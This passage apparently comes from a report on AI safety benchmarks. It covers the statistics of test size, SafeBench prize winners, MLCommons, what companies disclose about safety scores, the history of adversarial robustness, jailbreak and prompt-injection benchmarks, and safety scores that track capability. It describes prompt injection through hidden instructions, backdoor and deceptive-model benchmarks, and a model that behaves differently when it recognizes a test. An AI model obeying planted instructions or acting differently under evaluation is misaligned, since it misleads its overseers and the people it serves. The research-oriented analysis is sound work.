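Some of these rules are harder to follow for safety than for image recognition. Barnes's measure depends on human judgement of whether an output serves the user's intention. A single number can also hide a serious weakness. If a test has ten equally weighted categories of harm, a model that passes every item in nine and fails half the items in the tenth scores 95 percent. That may be acceptable if the tenth category is mild profanity, but not if it is help with making weapons.

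Designing a benchmark so that models start with low scores also has a drawback. The Center for AI Safety advises designers to remove the parts of a benchmark that models have already solved. Bowman and Dahl had objected to a similar practice, keeping only questions that an existing model gets wrong. Duan gives the safety example of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its designers selected some questions because GPT-3 answered them falsely, which puts models derived from GPT-3 at a disadvantage against other models.

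### How many items a 1 percent gain requires

The first rule in the table agrees with Bowman and Dahl's estimate, and a short calculation shows when it holds. If a model answers a share p of n test items correctly, the standard error of its score, a typical size for the error due to chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that scores 80 percent on 1,000 items this is 1.26 percentage points, which is already larger than the gain in question. Comparing two models adds a second source of error. If an old model scores 80 percent and a new one 81, and each answers its own random set of n items, the standard error of the difference is

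√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.19)/n).

If both models answer the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and largely cancels out. Only items that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. With d as the share of such items and g as the gain, the standard error becomes

√((d − g²)/n).

Suppose the new model corrects the old one's mistakes on 3 percent of items and makes new mistakes on 2 percent. Then d is 0.05 and g is 0.01.

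| Test items | Standard error of one score | Of the difference, separate items | Of the difference, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.26 points | 1.77 points | 0.71 points |
| 3,000 | 0.73 points | 1.02 points | 0.41 points |
| 10,000 | 0.40 points | 0.56 points | 0.22 points |

By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. A one-point gain is significant with 3,000 shared items but not even with 10,000 separate ones. Researchers would need about 3,900 shared items or 24,600 separate ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

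The rule of a few thousand items therefore holds for two similar models tested on the same items. Models from different companies tend to make more varied mistakes. If they disagreed on 20 percent of items, detecting a one-point difference with the same reliability would take nearly 16,000 shared items. Comparisons of published scores also lose the advantage of shared testing when companies use different prompts or different parts of a benchmark, and Duan notes that laboratories had used TruthfulQA in different ways.

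A benchmark can satisfy the design rule, rank models and work well as a compass, in Koyejo's sense, but still be too small to certify that a model is free of rare failures. As a rule of thumb, when a model passes all n items on a test, the 95 percent upper limit on its true failure rate is 3/n. A model that passes a test of 3,000 items could therefore still have a failure rate as high as 0.1 percent. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar requests a day would fail a thousand times daily.

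### Prizes for safety benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety first tried to increase the supply of benchmarks with prize money. In 2022 *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, up to $500,000 in total. Entrants needed only a short written proposal, and Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns were to judge. The money came through the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. An organizer initially told readers that the competition would continue, but it was later cancelled, apparently because the organizers had lost the funding, so it provides no evidence about whether prizes work.

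A second competition, SafeBench, opened in March 2024 with $250,000 from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. Entrants now had to submit a working benchmark or a detailed write-up with code, and to distinguish clearly between safety and general capability. The competition drew nearly 100 submissions and had eight winners, according to the Center for AI Safety's 2025 newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

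| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Skill at professional-level hacking exercises | 40 tasks |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist instructions hidden in the data they read | 97 tasks, over 600 security cases |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well backdoor attacks work on language models | Several attack types and models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit known flaws in web applications | 40 flaws |
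| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether text jailbreaks also work on models that accept images | 20,000 text prompts, 8,000 images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether detectors can identify deceptive models from their internals | 324 pairs of models |
| SAD | $20,000 | A model's knowledge of itself and its situation | Over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find and correct errors in biology lab procedures | Not given |

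The number of entries suggests that researchers were willing to build safety benchmarks, although some may have planned to do so without a prize. It isn't evidence that other researchers then tried to raise the scores. Four of the winners, Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench, measure abilities that could make a model more dangerous. They are useful as diagnostic benchmarks, but developers competing for the highest score would be competing to make models better at hacking or laboratory work. AgentDojo and JailBreakV come closer to the ImageNet pattern, because developers can try to make models resist more attacks.

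Cybench is also an exception to the design rules. It has 40 tasks worth 2.5 points each, so a score cannot rise by just one point, and at a score of 50 percent the standard error is about 8 points. Yet by the time of the awards, Anthropic and the British and American government AI safety institutes had all used it to evaluate leading models. The rule about detecting small gains matters for hill-climbing but is less important for tests of dangerous abilities. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can carry out a serious attack need difficult, realistic tasks more than precise rankings.

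### MLCommons and the comparison with computer speed

For its AI safety benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons drew on its experience with MLPerf, which it has run since 2018 to measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, write that MLPerf "helped drive an almost 50x improvement in system speed". They wanted their safety benchmark to assess models, track changes over time and give companies an incentive to improve.

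The measurement and uptake premises are much easier to satisfy for speed than for safety. MLPerf times a system on work that customers want done, so a better score is nearly the same as the benefit. Chip makers already had strong commercial reasons to build faster systems, though, and nobody can tell how much of the 50-fold gain the benchmark caused. A safety score is a proxy for how a model behaves in many situations outside the test, and the model's developer may not lose money when it behaves badly.

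The first version covered one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It distinguished typical, malicious and vulnerable users. Vidgen and colleagues defined 13 hazard categories and wrote tests for seven. They warned that nobody should use this trial version to judge a model's safety, and withheld the names of the models they tested.

The test had 43,090 prompts, far more than the design rule requires, but its builders generated them by combining sentence fragments. The Center for AI Safety warns that such data can be much less varied than its size suggests. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts that share a template and ρ is the correlation between results on them. With invented values of 50 for m and 0.2 for ρ, the test would be about as precise as one with 4,000 independent prompts.

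All the prompts in the trial version of the MLCommons test were public. Vidgen and colleagues expected to keep part of later versions secret, because companies could otherwise train on the test, deliberately or by accidentally collecting it from the web. A company that knows the categories of hazard but not the questions has more reason to improve safety in general. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test, and the planned regular updates make scores harder to compare over time. To make the test harder to game, MLCommons gave up some of the openness and stability that had helped ImageNet spread.

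Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives results from the successor, AILuminate. Several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but all the models tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. A model can look safe or unsafe depending on how hard the tester tries to make it fail, which is another reason a company's choice of test matters.

### Which safety scores companies publish

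If companies competed on safety benchmarks, they would report the same few scores with each release, as they do for mathematics and coding. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven prominent models, most from late 2025, had published results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Safety and responsible-AI benchmarks reported |
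|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Total | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers filled 57 percent of the possible entries for capability and 8 percent of those for safety. The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, since a company could report a newer safety test that isn't among the nine. Stanford HAI also points out that companies run internal safety tests and hire people to attack their models. But the companies rarely publish the results on a common scale, and without published results the tests can't start a public competition.

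Companies disclose different kinds of results even when they test for the same fault. VentureBeat compared what three of them had published about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave attack success rates for each setting, from 0 to 78.6 percent, and showed how they changed between one attempt and 200. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3. A customer could not tell from these figures which model was hardest to attack.

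Smaller developers often mention safety without giving comparable results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It found that almost all had a model card, a document that describes the model, and that safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2 percent of cases, though such a field need not contain a test result. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names across the model documents it studied, including 52 for evaluation alone. The largest gaps concerned safety-critical matters such as hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks.

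More evidence comes from reports on social harms, such as bias, privacy violations and environmental damage. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored the detail of 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one that readers could fully understand. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations 2.64. Part of the difference arises because the researchers searched for independent studies that had evaluated one of these harms, but included developers' reports even if they had evaluated none.

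Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined, including within individual companies. Meta, for example, published detailed bias evaluations for its early language models but only vague mentions of them for its most recent release. A company that had already built and published such tests could presumably have continued, so a lack of suitable benchmarks can't fully account for the decline.

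Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten developers. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Several said that toxic content gets much more attention because it can embarrass a company and its business customers. Ten people can't represent the industry, but their accounts fit Duan's prediction that companies would invest in safety where it also served their prestige or revenue.

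Those interests coincide on factual accuracy, since customers in law and medicine have little use for a model that invents facts. Stanford HAI says evaluation in this area is maturing. One public ranking, AA-Omniscience, tests models on 6,000 questions and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, much as Kalai and colleagues had recommended. Among 26 models, hallucination rates ranged from 22 to 94 percent. An independent company, Artificial Analysis, runs the test, so developers can't keep a poor result out of the ranking by omitting it from their release documents.

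## What robustness benchmarks achieved, 2013–2026

Companies publish few comparable safety scores, but academic researchers have competed on one kind for years. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and they call a model robust if it rarely misclassifies them. The problem has a precise definition, small standard datasets and a public leaderboard, so it is AI safety's longest test of the claim that a good metric leads to a solution. The main score rose from 44 to 75 percent over this period, although *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) estimates that researchers have written about 9,000 papers on the problem and concludes that nobody found a satisfactory long-term defence.

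### Robust accuracy and the training objective

Unlike ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy counts an image only if the model still classifies it correctly under the worst small change within a stated limit. For n test images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min_{δ∈S} 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, δ a change to the image and S the set of permitted changes. The term 1[…] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a single harmful change is enough to lose the image. On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and each may move by at most 8 steps, about 3 percent of the range.

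Testers cannot try every permitted change to an image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so testers search for harmful changes and count the images for which they find none. This gives an upper limit on the true figure, which a better search can only lower. Adding test items makes the score on an ordinary benchmark more reliable, but adding images here cannot make up for a weak search.

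Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the definition into a training objective:

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, D for the distribution of labelled images, and L for the loss, a penalty for a poor answer. The inner maximum finds the permitted change to a given image that raises the loss most. E averages this worst-case loss over images, and the outer minimum adjusts θ to reduce the average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, almost no permitted change could cause a wrong answer.

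Adversarial training gave robustness a training signal that nearly matches the benchmark, which honesty lacks. The method searches for a harmful change to each image at every training step, so with common settings a step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent accuracy against the strongest tests they had. They thought secure neural networks were "within reach", and they published their code and invited anyone to break the result.

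### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. Its organizers wanted to speed up progress by identifying the most successful ideas, which is the basic argument for benchmarks. They retest every submission with AutoAttack, a standard package of four automated attacks, and accept a lower figure if an outsider's attack produces one. The table gives selected records on CIFAR-10.

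| Date of paper | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 44% | 87.1% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| March 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| August 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| April 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| June 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The first row is Mądry and colleagues' network, with a score two points below their own measurement. The last row is *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which still led the ranking in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The same method also led on two other datasets.

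| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model gets 0.5 percent of unaltered images wrong, while the most robust model gets 6.4 percent of them wrong and about a quarter of altered ones. Part of the difference in accuracy on unaltered images comes from different network designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 12 points when compared with the best model of any design. Papers on robustness rarely report this loss of accuracy. It matters for the uptake premise because a company that adopted the most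 robust classifier would serve most of its customers worse.

Adversarial robustness attracted many researchers, which fits the attention premise, but the leaderboard accounts for little of that interest. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples when RobustBench was still new. The discovery of adversarial examples had drawn researchers to the field, and by then they already shared datasets and a customary limit on how much an input could be changed.

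According to Bunzel, no model on RobustBench dates from after 2024. That could mean progress has reached a limit, or only that researchers have moved to language models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports further improvements on all three datasets. Work has therefore continued outside RobustBench, and the two years without new entries are weak evidence of a limit.

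### How far more compute would go

Two groups have tried to measure the ceiling directly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the exact objective, the thoroughness of the inner search and the use of artificial training images. Then they took the best network at each level of compute and fitted the curve

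robust accuracy = C · (compute)^α.

The exponent α was 0.01, so ten times the compute would multiply accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02. That would raise a score of 60 percent to 61.4 percent, and a hundredfold increase in compute would raise it to 62.8 percent. Electricity use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to compute.

These figures are probably too pessimistic. The best of the 320 networks reached only 60.1 percent, while the record was 71 percent. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published result of 63.6 percent and got 59.9 percent, despite careful checking. This suggests that some leading recipes depend on details that papers don't record. Networks trained with artificial images also gained noticeably more from extra compute than networks trained without them.

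Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took up that last point. They modelled the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Further terms, omitted here, allow for the quality of the artificial images. The fit indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute, scored 71.6 percent against 70.7. With a larger budget and 500 million training samples, most of them artificial, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7.

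Less encouragingly, they forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited compute and perfect artificial images. Matching people, who also score about 90 percent, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their own best network took more than 10²¹ operations.

This extrapolation spans nearly nine powers of ten, so its details deserve little trust, and it assumes that methods don't improve. If better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for ordinary ImageNet classification, a billionfold saving would take 30 halvings, or about 22 years, not counting cheaper chips. Nobody has shown that robustness improves at that rate. But the June 2024 record came from modifying networks that were already trained, so longer training is not the only source of gains.

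Bartoldson and colleagues also asked why the curve should level off below 100 percent. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the team's best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the alteration had made the object unrecognizable or made it look convincingly like something else. If an altered picture of a horse now looks like another animal to everyone, any answer other than "horse" still counts as an error.

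| | All altered images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People (estimated) | 90.5% | 96.5% |

The estimate for people assumes they would get every image right that the network got right, and the alterations were designed to fool the network, not people. Removing the bad items raises both scores by about six points and leaves a gap of 17 points. The bad items therefore make a perfect score impossible but explain almost none of the gap between the network and people.

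### Blur, noise and other natural changes

Images also change for reasons that have nothing to do with an opponent. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as random noise, to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the score for each kind of corruption c as

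CE(c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where E is the error rate at severity s and f the network under test. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all 15. A second version, the relative score, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, to separate resistance to corruption from general accuracy.

The two versions of the score can give different results. Suppose, with invented figures, that AlexNet misclassifies 44 percent of clean images and 84 percent of blurred ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24 and 64 percent. The newer network's score is 64/84, or 76 percent, which looks like progress. Its relative score is 40/40, or 100 percent, because blur raises both networks' error rates by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in real networks, where relative robustness to corruption hardly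 changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

Larger models and datasets have since produced much better results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports failure rates on ImageNet-C for a range of models. In the table, ViT is a newer network design, shown in base (B) and large (L) sizes, and CLIP is a method for training a network to match pictures with their captions.

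| Model | Training data | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet challenge images | 39.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full ImageNet, then challenge images | 25.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Full ImageNet, then challenge images | 21.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million pictures | 38.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion pictures | 37.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 35.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 24.8% |
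| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion pictures | 21.7% |

From the first row to the third, the failure rate falls by almost half. In the CLIP rows, training on five times as many images from the same source lowered the rate by about one point, while training a larger network on the same dataset lowered it by almost eleven. The choice of images also mattered, since two large networks trained on different datasets differ by three points. These comparisons are rough because the larger networks also divide images into smaller patches, and some of the models work at higher resolution.

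*DINOv3* (August 2025) reported that its general-purpose vision model, which learns from images without captions, resisted ImageNet-C's corruptions better than the other models it compared. The model also beat its predecessor by 10 points on artistic renderings of ImageNet's categories, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Gains on several test sets at once are hard to explain by tuning to any one of them.

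This is close to what the solution premise predicts. General methods with more compute and data made vision models much more robust to natural corruption, as measured by ImageNet-C. As with FrontierMath, the higher scores don't show that the benchmark caused the improvement, since general progress in vision models would have raised them anyway.

### Why published defences failed when others tested them

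Published scores for defences against deliberate attacks were often wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three rounds of retesting. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered images and found that all ten could be evaded. A second team tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and got past seven. A third team retested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, and all thirteen failed. In total, 30 of the 32 failed. Retesters may pick targets they expect to beat, so this proportion isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but these were peer-reviewed papers, and several of the later ones were written with this kind of scrutiny in mind.

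A fixed set of attacks covers only some of the permitted changes to an input, so it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The gap between that limit and the true figure depends on the defence. Designers who know which attacks the test contains can block those and leave other weaknesses in place, perhaps without realizing it.

A defence can also interfere with the search for harmful changes. Most automated tests use the network's responses to guide this search. If a defence makes those responses misleading, the test finds nothing and the model is rated robust, even though the harmful changes still exist. The seven defences from 2018 had this fault. An adaptive test avoids it because the tester first studies how the defence works and then designs a search to suit it.

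Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose original paper reported 52.4 percent robust accuracy. AutoAttack, which is stronger than the tests in most papers but does not adapt to the defence, lowered the figure to 18.5 percent. One of its four attacks had done much better than the others, which suggested that the search was working poorly. RobustBench's organizers then ran a simple adaptive test, and the figure fell to 7.4 percent. The benchmark now flags any model that shows the same warning sign.

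The organizers also exclude some defences, including those that make random choices while classifying an image, because no standard test measures them reliably. Huang and colleagues note that adaptive tests have frequently broken defences of this kind. The rule keeps the ranking trustworthy but also excludes any randomized defence that works.

Mądry and colleagues' network is the main counterexample to this history of failures. Years of attacks lowered its measured robust accuracy by only about two percentage points. Adversarial training, the method used to train it, has remained the leading defense, and every competitive model on RobustBench still uses some form of it. The benchmark therefore separated the method that worked from dozens that only seemed to, which individual papers had not done.

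A defence that attackers have bypassed may still be useful in other ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one such defence gave substantial protection against common, unplanned changes to images.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Research on opponents has largely moved to language models, where the two best-known attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injection. HarmBench, released in 2024, tests resistance to jailbreaks. It combines a list of harmful requests with automated attacks and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful content, as judged by another model. AgentDojo, one of the SafeBench winners, tests prompt injection by giving an agent ordinary office tasks in a simulated environment, with hostile instructions planted in the data it reads. It records separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it followed the planted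 instruction.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that adversarial problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the one on CIFAR-10. An attacker on CIFAR-10 may change each colour value by up to 8 steps, but an attacker of a language model may write anything. This leaves no defined set S of allowed inputs to take a minimum over, and there is no agreed loss to put in the training objective. Automated searches also work poorly on text, and human experts still find stronger attacks, so a score depends on who did the testing.

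Using a model as a judge adds errors. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A developer who filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful outputs. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect safety score, which is why AgentDojo's separate record of completed tasks is valuable. Rando and colleagues consider AgentDojo's scoring more rigorous than that of most tests of prompt injection, but its environments are simulations, and adding tasks takes a lot of work.

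Success rates up to 2026 don't form a series like the one for CIFAR-10. Companies update their models without notice and change the filters around them, so two tests a few months apart may not measure the same system. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, which they consider average-case progress, but they think worst-case robustness has barely improved because most models still produce harmful content under attack. The AILuminate results and Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with this view, since both depend heavily on how hard the tester tries.

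The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99 percent of them would fail at least once in 200 attempts with a probability of 87 percent. In practice, the figure is lower if the model resists some requests every time, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Either way, a benchmark that allows one attempt per request doesn't measure how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

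Rando and colleagues also give arguments against their own view. Language models might be easier to protect in one respect, because a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context, whereas a classifier must still answer "cat" when shown a cat. Companies can also add filters and monitoring, which have clearly protected users, although they make independent testing harder. And the field may look worse than it did only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. The last point is fair, but it doesn't show whether the real problems are shrinking.

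### What an adaptive opponent changes

ImageNet-C and RobustBench differ mainly in that ImageNet-C averages a network's performance over many changes to an image, while RobustBench measures its performance under the worst permitted change. Suppose that one in a thousand of the permitted changes to an image would fool a network, and better training reduces that share to one in a million. A randomly chosen change is then a thousand times less likely to fool the network. But an opponent who can find the remaining harmful changes will still fool it, so its robust accuracy on that image is still zero.

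Researchers mostly solved natural corruption, as they had ImageNet and speech recognition, with a clear metric and a general method that improved with scale. For these problems, it was enough to make errors rare, which more data and larger networks do well. Adversarial robustness had an equally clear metric, a training objective that fit the goal better than most do, and thousands of papers. Researchers made real progress, but it slowed while models still misclassified a quarter of the images in a toy dataset under attack. The solution premise therefore needs the qualification that scale solves a problem more readily if success means doing well on average.

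Attackers also make a benchmark's ranking less reliable over time because they adapt to new defences. A defence that leads on last year's attacks may fall to the bottom on this year's. ImageNet didn't have this problem, since photographs don't change in response to a new classifier, and Recht and colleagues found the old ranking intact when they built a fresh test years later. RobustBench kept its ranking credible only by limiting the kinds of defence it accepts and inviting outsiders to lower the scores. HarmBench can't keep its ranking credible unless people keep adding to its fixed collection of attacks.

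Rando and colleagues want researchers to define small, formal problems for language models, like the 8-step limit for images. They argue that a field unable to make progress on such problems has little hope with vaguer ones. The CIFAR-10 record supports defining these problems, since a formal limit let researchers tell real defences from false ones. It gives less reason to expect that solving them would protect a deployed system, where an attacker need not respect the limit.

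Many safety problems involve no attacker. A model that invents a citation for an ordinary user is failing on ordinary input, so the record on natural corruption is a more relevant precedent than the record on adversarial attacks. Deception is harder to classify, because a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it would itself be the adversary.

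## Safety scores that rise with capability, 2024–2026

Scores on ImageNet-C rose largely because vision models improved in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks for language models behave the same way, and found that around half of those they examined were highly correlated with general capability. This weakens the measurement premise. If a score rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

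### From a table of scores to a correlation

The calculation starts with a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions, and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have had only pretraining.

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, so the next step standardizes each column. Every score x becomes z = (x − mean)/(standard deviation), which gives each benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The capability score of model i is then a weighted sum,

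cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is its standardized score on benchmark j. The weights wⱼ are the first principal component. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, these spread the models out the most. In practice, a benchmark that agrees with the others gets more weight than one that doesn't.

Finally, Ren and colleagues compare the capability score with each safety score, after arranging every safety score so that higher means safer. They use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Without ties it is

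ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of models and d the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and the paper prints it as a percentage.

The table below works through an invented case with five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Quiz on misconceptions | Honesty under pressure |
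|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.37 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 30 | −1.58 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 55 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 1.29 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 1.65 | 70 | 50 |

Both capability benchmarks have a mean of 50, with standard deviations of 24.5 and 14.1, which gives Model A standardized scores of −1.22 and −0.71. Two positively correlated benchmarks always get equal weights of 1/√2, so A's capability score is −1.93/√2, or −1.37. This single component captures 88 percent of the variance in the two columns.

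From weakest to strongest, the models are B, A, C, D and E. The quiz ranks them in the same order, except that C and D are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the honesty test they add up to 32, so ρ = −0.6. The quiz would be a poor guide to safety research, because a developer could raise the score just by building a stronger model.

Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, since ordering them at random would give a rank correlation of 0.9 or more in 5 of 120 cases. With 26 models, an unrelated test would show a correlation outside ±39 percent about one time in twenty. In the real data, the first principal component explained 70.8 percent of the variance for chat models and 78.3 percent for base models.

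Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety score with training compute, which they estimated for 21 of the 26 chat models as 6 × parameters × training tokens (pieces of words). By that formula, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

### Which scores followed capability

The table gives a selection of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
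|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Answering altered versions of GLUE questions | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
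| GCG attacks on HarmBench | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent, which is about the same as the correlation between ETHICS and general capability. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 percent as low.

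ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI records what a model does when bad conduct is rewarded. The first is closer to measuring a capability and the second a propensity. Ren and colleagues offer that distinction as a possible explanation, but they warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation with capability, because plausible arguments had often predicted the results badly. In their best example, robustness, AdvGLUE and the jailbreak tests both measure resistance to adversarial inputs, yet their correlations have opposite signs. The GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE adapts had a correlation of 61.7 percent, so altering the questions did not make the test less correlated with capability.

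The BBQ benchmark, which measures social bias with questions about short stories, contains both kinds of test. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names somebody is relying on a stereotype. Scores on this version have a −37.3 percent correlation with capability. In the other version, the story contains the answer, so the questions mostly test reading comprehension, and the correlation is 76.8 percent. The BBQ paper presented the second version as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety metric.

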